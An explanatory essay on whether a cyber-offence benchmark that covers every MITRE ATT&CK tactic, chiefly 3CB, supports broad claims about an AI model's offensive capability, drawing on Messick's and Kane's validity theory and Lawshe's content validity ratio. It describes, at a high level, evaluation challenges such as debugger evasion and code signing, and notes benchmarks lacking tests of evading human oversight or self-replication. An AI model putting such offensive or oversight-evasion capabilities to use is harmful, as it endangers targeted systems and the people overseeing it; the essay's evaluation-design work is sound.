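# Whether taxonomy coverage makes dangerous capability evaluations valid

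## Threat taxonomies, test blueprints and the meaning of validity

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would enable serious harm, such as parts of a cyberattack or steps towards a biological weapon. AI companies and governments run these tests on new models, usually before release. Some evaluators build theirs on a threat taxonomy, a published classification of the steps or methods attackers use. They write one or a few scored challenges, called items, for each category, have the model attempt them all, and add up the results. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) is one such test for cyber offence and has 15 items.

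People tend to draw conclusions from the total that are much broader than the items. If a model solves the item in every category, they conclude that it is a capable attacker overall. If it solves three out of fourteen, they conclude that it is not, and perhaps that the developer can safely release it. Either way they assume that one item from each category can represent offensive capability as a whole. Psychologists who study testing have argued about such assumptions since at least the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary for judging them comes from their field.

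### What rests on the result

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining separate danger tests into one profile of a model, traces these evaluations to Shevlane and colleagues, who proposed a way of evaluating extreme risks, and to Phuong and colleagues, who put it into practice with tests of cyber skill, self-proliferation (whether a model can spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning (whether it can reason about itself and its situation). *FUSE* also argues that nobody can define a dangerous capability without a threat model, an account of who might attack what, and how. A published taxonomy already supplies part of that account, which helps explain the appeal of taxonomies.

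Leading developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which new hazards become feasible and the company considers extra safeguards or limits on deployment. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the thresholds for cyber offence. A model reaches Google's first cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. It reaches the threshold set by Magic, a smaller developer, when it is effective in real offensive operations. Both thresholds concern harm in the world, so a developer needs more than a score on a set of test items to apply them.

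Such decisions are now routine. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, then an unreleased model, led the company to conclude in August 2026 that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the "critical" level of its own risk framework. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released a single model in two forms because of its capabilities. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. The law also plays a part, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's safety practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

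An evaluation score seldom determines by itself whether a model is released, and probably should not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a graduated set of minimum thresholds for cyber capability, but reaching one only leads to closer scrutiny of the model. The decision to deploy still requires the company's own risk assessment, an evaluation of its safeguards and a governance review.

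### The structure of ATT&CK

3CB is based on ATT&CK, a taxonomy that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's researchers created the first version in 2013 for exercises in which one team imitated known attackers inside a monitored network and another tried to detect them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). They wanted to measure how well defenders performed against documented attacker behaviour. ATT&CK therefore began as an aid to defence and was not designed to test attackers' skills.

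In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's aim at one point of an operation, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls these the "why" and the "how". For example, persistence is the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. One of its techniques is Pre-OS Boot, which covers methods that take effect before the operating system starts. Pre-OS Boot has three sub-techniques, which name the kind of component involved. Procedures are the level below sub-techniques, and are the specific implementations that real attackers have used. Strom and colleagues point out that attackers keep changing, so nobody can know all the procedures for a technique in advance.

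Version 15.1, the edition from 2024 on which 3CB rests, has 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. These are the figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2024) for the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which deals with company networks and cloud services; mobile devices and industrial control systems have lists of their own. (MITRE revises the lists about twice a year, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) put the Enterprise figures at 15, 227 and 479 as of October.)

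A technique can serve several aims and so appear under several tactics. Each sub-technique is a special case of exactly one parent technique, so the 3CB paper's total of 637 techniques includes both general methods and their special cases.

Coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories that have at least one item, depends heavily on the level at which it is measured. A test with one item per tactic, each exercising a single technique, covers every tactic but only 14 of the 202 techniques, or about 7%, and at most about 3% of the sub-techniques. Sampling density is the number of items per category relative to how much the category contains and how varied it is. This test has only one item per tactic, and a tactic contains more than fourteen techniques on average.

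Strom and colleagues at MITRE warn against reading ATT&CK as a checklist. They call coverage of every technique unrealistic, even for the defenders and professional testers they had in mind, and describe ATT&CK as a record of known behaviour, not a complete list of ways to attack software. Most of its entries come from public threat intelligence and incident reports. MITRE also explains that the tactics have no fixed order and that a single intrusion may leave some of them out.

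### Blueprints, domains and constructs

People who write exams work from a test blueprint. *A practical guide to test blueprinting* (2019) describes it as a statement of a test's key elements, including the content and the emphasis on each area. In practice, the blueprint sets out the categories, the number of items in each, and each category's weight in the score.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, describe an invented maths exam with 100 items, of which 25 test number sense, 35 test patterns, functions and algebra, and 40 test geometry and measurement. The same items are also classified by the kind of thinking they demand, with 25 for knowledge and comprehension, 35 for application, and 40 for analysis and evaluation. If each item earns one mark, geometry and measurement make up 40% of the result. Someone has to choose that percentage, and they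 usually base it on the curriculum for school exams and on a practice analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do, for licensing exams.

A cyber evaluation with one item per tactic has a blueprint too, even if nobody wrote it down. The blueprint has fourteen equally weighted categories with one item in each, and ATT&CK takes the place of the curriculum. A math exam with one question each on number sense, algebra and geometry would also cover all three of its areas, but few schools would want to award a grade based on three questions.

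A test's items are meant to measure a construct, the attribute that a score should reflect. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the evaluations discussed here, the attribute is a model's overall offensive capability. The content domain is the concrete body of tasks and knowledge that the designers use to specify the construct. Content validity is the degree to which a test's items are relevant to that domain and representative of it. Items can be relevant without being representative, as when each is a fair example of offensive work but the set misses half the domain. They can also fall under every heading but only touch on what the heading is about.

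Cronbach and Meehl wrote that an investigator shows content validity by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically, but that this works only for someone who accepts that universe as the definition of what the test measures. If no universe of content is adequate, and neither is any criterion (an outcome outside the test that the score should predict, such as success in a whole attack), the investigator must study the construct by other means. ATT&CK lists what known attackers have done, and a model might be dangerous in ways that nobody has yet recorded. A good sample of the list is therefore enough only for someone who takes offensive capability to be mastery of the listed techniques and nothing more.

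Outside evidence is not always available to fill the gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that covers properties such as situational awareness, leaves criteria out of its analysis because those properties have no established gold-standard measures. Outside evidence is somewhat easier to get for cyber offence, since researchers can at least stage an attack in a simulated network and see how far a model gets.

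### Validity as a matter of interpretation

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the most influential definition of validity. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a property of the scores' meaning and any action people base on it, "not a property of the test or assessment as such." On this view, nobody can say whether a benchmark is valid until someone specifies the conclusion they want to draw from it. Scores on the same fourteen items could be good evidence that a developer's new model beats its old one at those tasks but poor evidence that the new model is safe to release.

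Messick combined the older types of validity into one overall judgement with six aspects, including content. Strictly speaking, this makes "content validity" a misnomer, because validity, unlike content, is not a feature of the test. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond acknowledge this logic, but the dispute is mostly about naming, and they keep the term because practitioners find it useful.

Messick's two sources of invalidity, both of which he thought were at work in every assessment, matter more to evaluators. One is construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test is too narrow to include important parts of the construct. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two kinds of cyber offence test that can illustrate the problem. One consists of discrete challenges in skills such as web penetration, reverse engineering and cryptography. The other puts a model in 32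 simulated environments to see whether it can carry out attacks autonomously. An evaluator who ran only the discrete challenges would not measure whether the model can take an attack from reconnaissance to its final objective. Adding more categories would not necessarily help, because joining the steps together is not itself a category.

Construct-irrelevant variance, the opposite fault, is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a knowledge test that requires so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. Refusals can have the same effect in cyber evaluations. On 3CB, OpenAI's o1 models solved few challenges, which the paper attributes to aggressive safety filtering. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of skill would have underrated the models. Irrelevant easiness also occurs, as when a musician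 is asked to sight-read a familiar piece, or a model meets a challenge whose solution was in its training data. In a safety decision, irrelevant difficulty leads to false reassurance, while irrelevant easiness leads to a false alarm.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admitted that this is often contentious. A refusal is irrelevant to what a model is able to do, but relevant to what harm the public could do with the model as released, including its filter. The same two faults also occur in tests of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an AI assistant can raise participants' scores through fluent or wordy output without improving their own ability.

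### Three claims from one score

Evaluators and their readers use scores to support three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that the model can do this item. A recorded success is strong evidence for this, but not conclusive. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and it distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. One success in ten attempts shows that success is possible but leaves its reliability in doubt. Repeating the item helps to measure that reliability, but provides no new evidence about the rest of the category.

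The claim that the model is competent across the domain is much stronger, because it generalises from a sample of tasks to the whole domain. To support it, the test should meet Roger Lennon's 1956 definition of content validity, quoted by Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, which requires the responses to the items to be a representative sample of the responses to a whole "universe of situations". Whether a handful of items can do this depends on how similar the tasks within a category are, and on whether a model that is good at some kinds of task is generally good at the others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives some reason for caution about the latter. It finds that exploit development and vulnerability discovery advance at different rates, and a single total would conceal a gap between them.

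An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous or, in its broadest form, that it cannot do serious harm. Disproving the domain claim does not establish an inability claim, because a model can lack competence across the domain and still be dangerous. It might be poor at most of ATT&CK but do damage with the few techniques it has mastered, since an intrusion need not involve every tactic. Or a person might supply the missing steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls this the uplift scenario, in which the AI collaborates with a human attacker, and distinguishes it from the autonomy scenario, in which the AI runs the attack from end to end.

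Failures on test items are also hard to interpret. They are evidence of inability only if the evaluators worked seriously at elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and software used to draw out a model's best performance. Even then, there is still a gap between benchmark results and real-world risk. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of incidents and research, lists the relationship between benchmark measures and operational risk among the main limits on its findings. These problems help explain OpenAI's wording about Astra. The company said that it could not rule out critical capabilities, meaning that its evidence did not support a claim of inability. It did not have to show that the model had those capabilities.

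### Four positions

Researchers disagree on how far coverage of a taxonomy supports the larger claims. The 3CB paper holds that items covering every category of an established taxonomy sample the whole space of offensive skills, and so represent a model's overall capability. Messick and later validity theorists treat coverage as one piece of evidence in a validity argument, which is an explicit chain of inferences from a score to a conclusion or decision. Each inference needs its own support. Another view, which comes from research on human intelligence, is that coverage matters little if scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another (a positive manifold), because many different selections of items would then rank models in much the same order. Others want evaluators to test whole attacks instead of categories, since a model may manage every step separately and still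 fail to combine them.

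## The case that covering every category supports the claim

Exam writers have long assumed that a short test can stand for a large subject, as long as they sample the subject according to a plan and have experts check the questions. Evaluators who cover every category of a threat taxonomy do much the same, using ATT&CK (or, for biological threats, a list such as the Bacterial Biothreat Schema) in place of a syllabus. Their case looks strongest when compared with the usual alternative, testing a model on whatever challenges are available.

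### From a sample to a domain

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, following Sireci's 1998 scheme, include two elements in content validity besides relevance and representativeness. One is domain definition, a description of the subject detailed enough to show what falls inside it. The other is the quality of the procedures for writing, reviewing and scoring the items.

An inference from the sample to the domain needs all four. If the definition is vague, nobody can say what the items are a sample of. Poor procedures can also spoil a well-planned sample, for instance when confusing instructions make people fail a task they could have done.

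Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, describe the usual steps in designing a test. The designers define the domain and its facets, decide how difficult or abstract the items should be, write a pool of items for each facet, and decide what proportion of the test each facet should get. Wilson and colleagues say it is best practice to have experts examine the finished test as well, although some test authors might argue that following these steps properly guarantees a valid test. The experts consider whether each item reflects the definition of its facet and whether the items together cover every aspect of that facet.

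Licensing exams suit this reasoning particularly well. *Content validity*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives the example of a radiography certification exam whose content comes from a survey of the procedures radiographers use. The job largely consists of those procedures, so inferring job competence from exam results takes only a short step. ATT&CK is more like such a survey than a school syllabus, since most of its entries come from reports of what attackers have done. A defender of taxonomy-based tests can therefore say that the test blueprint rests on evidence about attackers' work, not just on a committee's opinion of what attackers ought to know.

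*Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (Haynes, Richard and Kubany, 1995) calls content validity dynamic because the domain being tested changes. Evidence that a test's items represent the domain can therefore go out of date, even if nobody alters the items.

### Lawshe's content validity ratio

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, US civil rights legislation and a few court cases extended the use of content validity from the classroom to hiring. C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, worried that courts and enforcement agencies would decide what counted as good evidence if his profession could not agree. As Wilson and colleagues recount, he presented a simple measure of expert agreement at a small conference in 1974 and published it the next year.

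Each member of a panel rates every item as "essential", "useful, but not essential", or "not necessary". If N is the number of experts and n_e is the number who choose "essential", the content validity ratio (CVR) of the item is

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does.

Suppose eight professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, rate a password-finding challenge. If seven of them call it essential, the ratio is (7 − 4)/4, or 0.75. If six do, it is 0.5. Lawshe supplied a table of minimum values, which his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated, so that users could rule out agreement by luck. The minimum for eight experts is 0.75, so the challenge passes with seven votes and fails with six. The line falls there because, if every expert chose at random between "essential"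 and "not essential", seven or more would choose "essential" about 3.5% of the time, which is below the conventional limit of 5%. Six or more would do so about 14% of the time.

Small panels therefore need to be nearly unanimous. With seven experts the minimum is 0.99, so an item fails if even one expert dissents. The minimum drops to 0.29 with forty experts.

The ratio measures the relevance of an item, but not the breadth of a test. A panel could give every item a ratio of 1 even if the set left out half the domain, because the experts rate only the items in the set. A taxonomy helps by giving designers a list of headings to check the set against. In the best version of the coverage argument, experts vouch for each item, and designers use the taxonomy to make sure that no major part of the domain goes untested.

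However, these methods were developed around much longer tests. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR*, a guide for researchers, mentions that some of the job-performance instruments in Lawshe's examples may have hundreds of items.

### From hacking competitions to ATT&CK

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* is the clearest application of this reasoning to AI. Andrey Anurin and four colleagues released it in October 2024 and revised it that November. At the time, most interactive tests of models' hacking skills used capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles, often from competitions, in which the player breaks into or analyses a system to find a secret string called the flag.

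Anurin and colleagues objected to building a benchmark out of existing puzzles for two reasons. Many of the puzzles are public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. The puzzles also cover only what their organisers chose to set, and some benchmarks claim to measure general cyber capability while covering only particular parts of it. If a model solves 60% of the puzzles in a competition archive, it is hard to tell what share of any wider domain it could handle. A test based on a taxonomy has a stated domain, so critics can at least identify what is missing from it.

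The team considered several ways of classifying attacks, including Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis. They chose ATT&CK as the most widely adopted and most comprehensive. They used its Enterprise part, which they thought more relevant to AI-driven catastrophes than the parts for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

To decide which challenges to write first, someone the paper calls "a cybersecurity expert" graded every technique and sub-technique on two three-point scales. The first scale graded priority, from "do not implement" to "strongly consider using". The second graded how hard the technique would be to simulate. The easiest techniques needed no simulated organisation, network traffic or human behaviour, while the hardest needed simulated people and would probably raise legal problems.

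The priority scale resembles Lawshe's ratings, but it provides much weaker evidence. With a panel of one, the content validity ratio can only be 1 or −1, so it cannot show that experts agree. The expert also graded techniques before the challenges existed, and the paper reports no panel review of the finished challenges. A challenge can be a poor example of its technique even when the technique is essential to cyber offence.

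Choosing techniques partly because they are easy to simulate also affects what the sample can represent. The initial access challenge, for instance, involves an email with a link, but the simulated recipient follows every link it receives. The model knows this, so it does not have to persuade anyone. A panel of penetration testers might still call the challenge useful, but several of them could easily decline to call it "essential".

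The finished set has 15 original challenges, each testing a specific technique. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated simulated environment, by typing commands into a terminal and reading the output. It can take any route to the flag. The team published 11 challenges and withheld the four hardest, partly for ethical reasons and partly to check later whether models had trained on the public ones.

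The project's code repository has looser rules for outside contributors. They may take inspiration from existing capture-the-flag tasks, which weakens the protection against memorisation. Their challenges should also be solvable in about 20 steps by a model roughly as capable as GPT-4. This rule is practical, since a challenge no model can solve is hard to debug, but it keeps new challenges within reach of a 2023 model, however many categories they cover.

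The 3CB paper describes the benchmark as "designed to represent all skills relevant to the cyber offense domain", but elsewhere calls its fifteen challenges a sampling of those skills. The second description is more reasonable, since fifteen challenges cannot contain them all. The leaderboard on the 3CB website uses this sample to rate risk, marking a model that has solved 13 or more challenges as "high potential risk" and one that has solved at least eight as "limited potential risk". Every challenge counts equally towards these thresholds, whichever tactic it represents.

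### What the 2024 runs found

Anurin and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, in 80 agent configurations. A configuration includes the model's instructions and the format in which it must write its commands. They ran each model on each challenge at least ten times per elicitation variation and used the best configuration for each pairing of model and challenge. They counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded at least once.

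To find out how far the results depended on the challenge, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model:

y_ij = β₀ + β₁x₁ij + β₂x₂ij + β₃x₁ijx₂ij + u_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is 1 if attempt i at challenge j succeeded and 0 if it failed. The terms x₁ and x₂ stand for the AI model and the challenge. Their product allows for an AI model doing better or worse on a particular challenge than expected from its general level. u_j is a random effect for the challenge, and ε_ij is the remaining error.

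Performance varied strongly across challenges (χ²(14) = 52.37, p < 0.001). If the challenge made no difference, this statistic would average 14 and exceed about 36 only once in a thousand times. Which challenges were hard also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer overall, always solved a challenge about evading a debugger (a tool for inspecting running programs), while GPT-4o solved it in only 43% of runs. But GPT-4o solved one of the hardest challenges, which involved finding and exploiting a vulnerable service, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The authors concluded that offensive capabilities are specific to the task and that no model excels at all of them.

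This is good evidence for part of the coverage argument. If performance varies so much from task to task, a benchmark of only web exploits could give a badly wrong estimate of a model's ability, and requiring an item from every category offers some protection. Pollsters do something similar when they divide a population into groups and sample from each. However, 3CB has roughly one challenge per tactic, so the analysis cannot separate differences between tactics from differences between challenges. The debugger challenge may have been hard for GPT-4o because the model is weak at hiding from defenders, or because of a quirk of its environment. The result shows the need for a broad sample, but it does not show that ATT&CK's tactics are the right way to divide the domain.

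Format also made a large difference. The team had models write their commands in three text formats: XML, Markdown and JSON. GPT-4o completed challenges 24.7 percentage points more often with XML than with JSON. The choice of format has nothing to do with hacking skill, so this difference is construct-irrelevant variance. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 were more consistent across formats, so an evaluator could not correct for the problem by adding the same number of points to every model's score. The team dealt with this by keeping only the best configuration, but acknowledged that such variable results suggest they had not reached the limit of what each model could do.

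Wider coverage solves neither this problem nor that of the safety filters that lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1 models. A filter that blocks offensive requests is likely to block them in many categories, so more categories would only add more failures of the same kind. Refusals by other models were surprisingly hard to identify. Researchers often take an apology as a sign of refusal, but in many cases the model was apologising for its own lack of skill.

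The 3CB paper's discussion of its limitations is more modest than its headline claim. It says that the benchmark covers every tactic but needs to extend to the many techniques and sub-techniques below, and it invites others to help reach all 637. It also says that the representativeness of the sample "can still be much improved". With one challenge for each entry, the full version would be more than 40 times the size of the present one, and the paper suggests that some techniques may need several. So the people who built 3CB do not seem to think that one challenge per tactic is enough, and they treat it as a first instalment.

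### Where scores stand

The version of 3CB for Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, can run eleven challenges on newer models. Its documentation reports a success rate of 0.818 for GPT-4o in a single pass, or nine of the eleven challenges, with a standard error of 0.116. The documentation also quotes 73% from the original paper, but describes the two figures as not directly comparable because the prompts differ and the Inspect version does not use the original command formats. The Inspect version also omits the four hardest challenges.

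(The published averages are not entirely consistent either. An appendix to the original paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 59% and calls it the top performer, with GPT-4o second.)

The documentation gives no score for any current model. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from June, still lists GPT-4o's 73% as the best result on 3CB. Current models would almost certainly do better. The best scores on Cybench, a benchmark of competition puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Models have improved considerably since then.

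If several of today's models solved all fifteen challenges, 3CB could no longer distinguish between them. It would place them in the same risk class as a 2024 model that had solved thirteen. Its coverage of ATT&CK would be unchanged, because coverage concerns the range of a test's content, not its difficulty. Exam designers decide on difficulty separately, and a list of tactics doesn't help them decide how hard the challenges should be.

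### How labels decide whether coverage is complete

The 3CB paper says that its challenges cover all 14 tactics, but the table of challenges in a web version of the paper lists only 13 of them. Privilege escalation and defense evasion appear twice each, and no challenge is labeled resource development, the tactic of preparing tools and infrastructure before an attack.

The missing tactic may be present under another name. In a challenge called "sign", the model creates a signing key, signs a program with it and submits the program to a checker. The table lists this under defense evasion, but the results section labels it T1587, ATT&CK's number for developing capabilities. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) has a sub-technique for attackers who create their own code-signing certificates, and Glexia, a security company that republishes ATT&CK with notes, places it under resource development.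 The Inspect version also uses that category, naming the task "resourcedevelopment_signing".

An expert could reasonably choose either label, because the challenge involves both creating the key and signing the program. ATT&CK has a separate entry, Subvert Trust Controls: Code Signing, for attackers who create, acquire or steal signing materials and use them to sign their malware. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* lists many groups that have done this.

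Another challenge has a similar discrepancy. "Binpwn", in which the model analyses a program to extract a hidden string, counts as privilege escalation in the table. The results section numbers it T1552, and the 3CB website gives a sub-technique of T1552 to a different challenge, which the table files under credential access. The paper therefore supports two different blueprints for the same fifteen challenges:

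| Tactic | Challenges by the table's labels | Challenges by the technique numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | 0 | 1 |
| Defense evasion | 2 | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 1 |
| Credential access | 1 | 2 |
| Each of the other ten tactics | 1 | 1 |
| Tactics covered | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

Each model's total is the same in both columns, because each challenge still counts once. But only one column shows how a model does at resource development.

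Changes to ATT&CK complicate this further. In April 2026 MITRE split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment, which brought the Enterprise total to 15. Glexia's *T1553.002* now places code signing under defense impairment. If "sign" goes there and the debugger challenge counts as stealth, both new tactics have a challenge but resource development has none. If "sign" counts as resource development, the debugger challenge is the only one for both new tactics. As long as each challenge counts under only one tactic, 3CB cannot cover all 15. This is a small example of what Haynes and colleagues meant by "dynamic", since the taxonomy has changed while the challenges have stayed the same.

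The public Inspect version of 3CB covers much less. It lacks the four withheld challenges and those for persistence and exfiltration, and it adds a Python programming exercise and a web navigation task that aren't in the table. Even if "sign" counts as resource development, the eleven tasks cover only eight of the original 14 tactics. Execution, persistence, credential access, lateral movement, command and control, and exfiltration have no challenge of their own, although counting "binpwn" as credential access would raise the total to nine. An evaluator who reported a score from this version as a 3CB result could easily give the impression of full coverage.

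A defender of 3CB could fairly reply that one disputed tactic out of 14 makes little difference to a model's total score. The dispute matters more for the argument that the total represents offensive capability, which rests mainly on complete coverage. Whether coverage is complete depends on someone's judgement about which tactic each challenge belongs to. Designers could test that judgement by asking several experts to assign the challenges to tactics without seeing the intended labels, and publishing how often they agreed.

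### OCCULT

OCCULT (2025), MITRE's own framework for evaluating language models in offensive cyber operations, has a more elaborate blueprint. It maps tests to ATT&CK's tactics and techniques, and also distinguishes the ways an attacker might use a model. The model may answer a human operator's questions, work alongside people and other tools, or act autonomously. The result is a grid, like the maths exam that classified each item by topic and by the kind of thinking it demanded.

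Crossing the 14 tactics of 2024 with these three modes of use gives 42 cells. All of 3CB's challenges test a model acting autonomously, so they can fill at most 14 cells. A model that fails the lateral movement challenge might still give a human attacker good advice about lateral movement, and 3CB has no challenge that would reveal this.

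## The case that coverage is one part of a validity argument

Experts can approve every item in a test, and agree that the items cover every part of the subject, before anyone has taken the test. This is why Messick thought that expert judgements of content could not establish validity by themselves. He thought the same of a single correlation between scores and a later outcome. People who share his view still want good coverage, but they treat it as evidence for one step between a score and a conclusion, and want separate evidence for the other steps.

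### Messick's six aspects

Messick's six aspects of validity are content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential. He meant them as a check on whether an argument for an interpretation of scores addresses everything important. No particular kind of evidence is required, but anyone who leaves out an aspect has to explain why that is acceptable. Suppose an evaluator has 14 cyber challenges, one for each tactic in the 2024 edition of ATT&CK, and wants to report a model's total score as its overall offensive capability.

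Coverage helps most with the content aspect of validity. The evaluator needs to know the limits of the domain, and ATT&CK defines them reasonably well. The tasks should also reflect what is functionally important in the domain. Messick thought importance could mean either what people in the domain do or what distinguishes experts from everyone else. These can differ, because a technique that is common in incident reports may be easy for any novice, while the skills of the best intruders may seldom appear there. ATT&CK mainly describes what attackers do, and a test with one item per tactic doesn't even reflect how often they use each tactic.

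A taxonomy provides stronger evidence when it exposes a gap in a set of benchmarks than when it shows a question under every heading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto a list of AI capabilities drawn from the EU AI Act. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Those benchmarks therefore cannot support claims about losing control of AI.

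The substantive aspect concerns how test takers arrive at their answers. Messick wanted evidence that they use the processes the tasks are meant to require, and suggested asking them to think aloud or recording their eye movements. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the log of its commands, along with any reasoning it wrote. 3CB allows any route to the flag, so a model may solve a credential access challenge without using the intended technique. Someone has to read the logs to find out which technique it used, however many techniques the benchmark covers.

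Messick connected these two aspects by noting that "representative" has two meanings. A set of tasks can be a representative sample of a domain, and a single task can represent a real activity by simulating it faithfully. 3CB's initial access challenge includes that tactic in the sample but simulates it poorly, because the recipient needs no persuading.

The structural aspect concerns how the results are combined. Adding up marks assumes that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. There are 6,435 different combinations of eight challenges that a model could solve out of 3CB's 15, and the project's leaderboard puts all of them in the same risk class. Some of those combinations would be far more useful to an attacker than others. The evaluator could report separate scores instead of a total, or set a minimum for particular tactics. A minimum for every tactic would be wrong,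 because real intrusions can skip tactics. Choosing a scoring rule requires a theory of how the skills combine in an attack, which a list of tactics does not provide.

Evidence for generalizability comes from correlations between the tasks in the test and other tasks from the same domain. Messick described a trade-off between accurately describing performance on a complex task and drawing conclusions about the wider construct, because complex, realistic tasks take so long that a test has room for only a few. The trade-off is slightly different for AI models. Running a model on the same challenge a hundred times is fairly easy, but only new challenges provide evidence about the rest of the tactic, and someone has to design and build each one. Psychologists have statistical methods for estimating how much performance varies within a category, but these need at least two items per category.

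For the external aspect, the evaluator checks whether the total correlates more closely with other tests of offensive skill and with success in simulated attacks than with measures of different abilities. If it correlated just as closely with a test of ordinary programming, the challenges might mostly measure programming. Coverage cannot rule this out, because 14 challenges with 14 different labels might all depend on the same scripting skills.

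The consequential aspect is the most controversial. Messick counted a bad outcome as evidence of invalidity when it arose because the test left out something relevant or included something irrelevant. An accurate low score may keep someone out of a job, but he regarded that as a question of social policy. If a developer released a model because of its low total, and criminals then exploited a skill that the test had missed, the harm would be evidence against interpreting the low total as a sign that the model was safe to release. Messick also thought that the name of a construct carries value judgements. For example, the word "catastrophic" in 3CB's full name makes a high score sound alarming before anyone has asked what the challenges measure.

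### Kane's interpretive argument

Messick's list helps evaluators notice what is missing, but it doesn't tell them what to do first. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that testing specialists had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kinds to collect. People then choose whatever is convenient, and in the worst case they collect one easy kind of evidence and treat it as enough to establish validity. Kane compared this to making good time in a plane that has lost its radio and compass.

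His solution was to write down the interpretive argument, meaning all the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to a conclusion or decision. He then used a second argument, the validity argument, to assess whether the interpretive argument is plausible.

Kane gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to decide whether new students should take calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebraic skills, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also makes assumptions that are easier to overlook, such as that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course. Even a perfect algebra test would be no use for placing students if the remedial course taught them nothing.

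One part of a validity argument can fail while others hold. If the calculus teacher covered the necessary algebra in class, the test would be a poor guide to who was ready for calculus, but it could still be a good measure of algebra. If the test depended heavily on reading ability, both conclusions would be doubtful. Likewise, an evaluator can reject the claim that a cyber score measures overall offensive capability and still use it as a record of which challenges a model can solve.

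Kane's most useful advice for evaluators is to work on the weakest assumptions. The college needs to check the pass mark, but it doesn't need a study to prove that calculus involves algebra. Kane divided validation into a formative stage, in which designers build a plausible case for an interpretation, and a summative stage, in which researchers use data to try to refute it. Mapping items to ATT&CK and asking experts to rate them belong almost entirely to the formative stage, and once that work is reasonably good, more of it adds little.

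Messick replied that an argument may be incomplete or miss the point, in which case nobody tests the assumptions its author forgot. His example was Kane's own 1992 account of the algebra test, which listed seven assumptions but none about the structural aspect. Kane therefore never asked whether skill in one part of algebra should make up for weakness in another. *The interpretation-use argument*, an article on assessment in the health professions, favours Kane's approach but notes that others have criticised it as too flexible to be practical. The two frameworks work well together, since Kane's helps to set priorities and Messick's helps to find missing assumptions.

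### From fourteen passes to broad capability

Accounts of Kane's approach usually divide the reasoning into four inferences. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that covers simulation-based tests, describes them as stages that every assessment goes through. An assessor records a performance as a score, uses several scores to infer how the test-taker performs in the test setting generally, infers real-life performance from that, and bases a decision on it. Each inference has a warrant, the assumption that justifies it. For a model that has passed an item in every tactic, the argument is as follows.

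| Inference | Conclusion | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model carried out the intended technique in all 14 challenges | Only a model that carries out the technique can find the flag |
| Generalization | It could solve most similar challenges in every tactic | Each challenge is typical of its tactic |
| Extrapolation | It has broad offensive capability against real targets | The challenges contain what makes real attacks difficult |
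| Decision | The developer should add safeguards or delay release | Models above the pass mark are dangerous enough to justify the cost |

(The argument needs another step if "broad offensive capability" means an underlying attribute and not just a record of success at many tasks. For conclusions about a theoretical construct, Kane counts five inferences, as *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* explains.)

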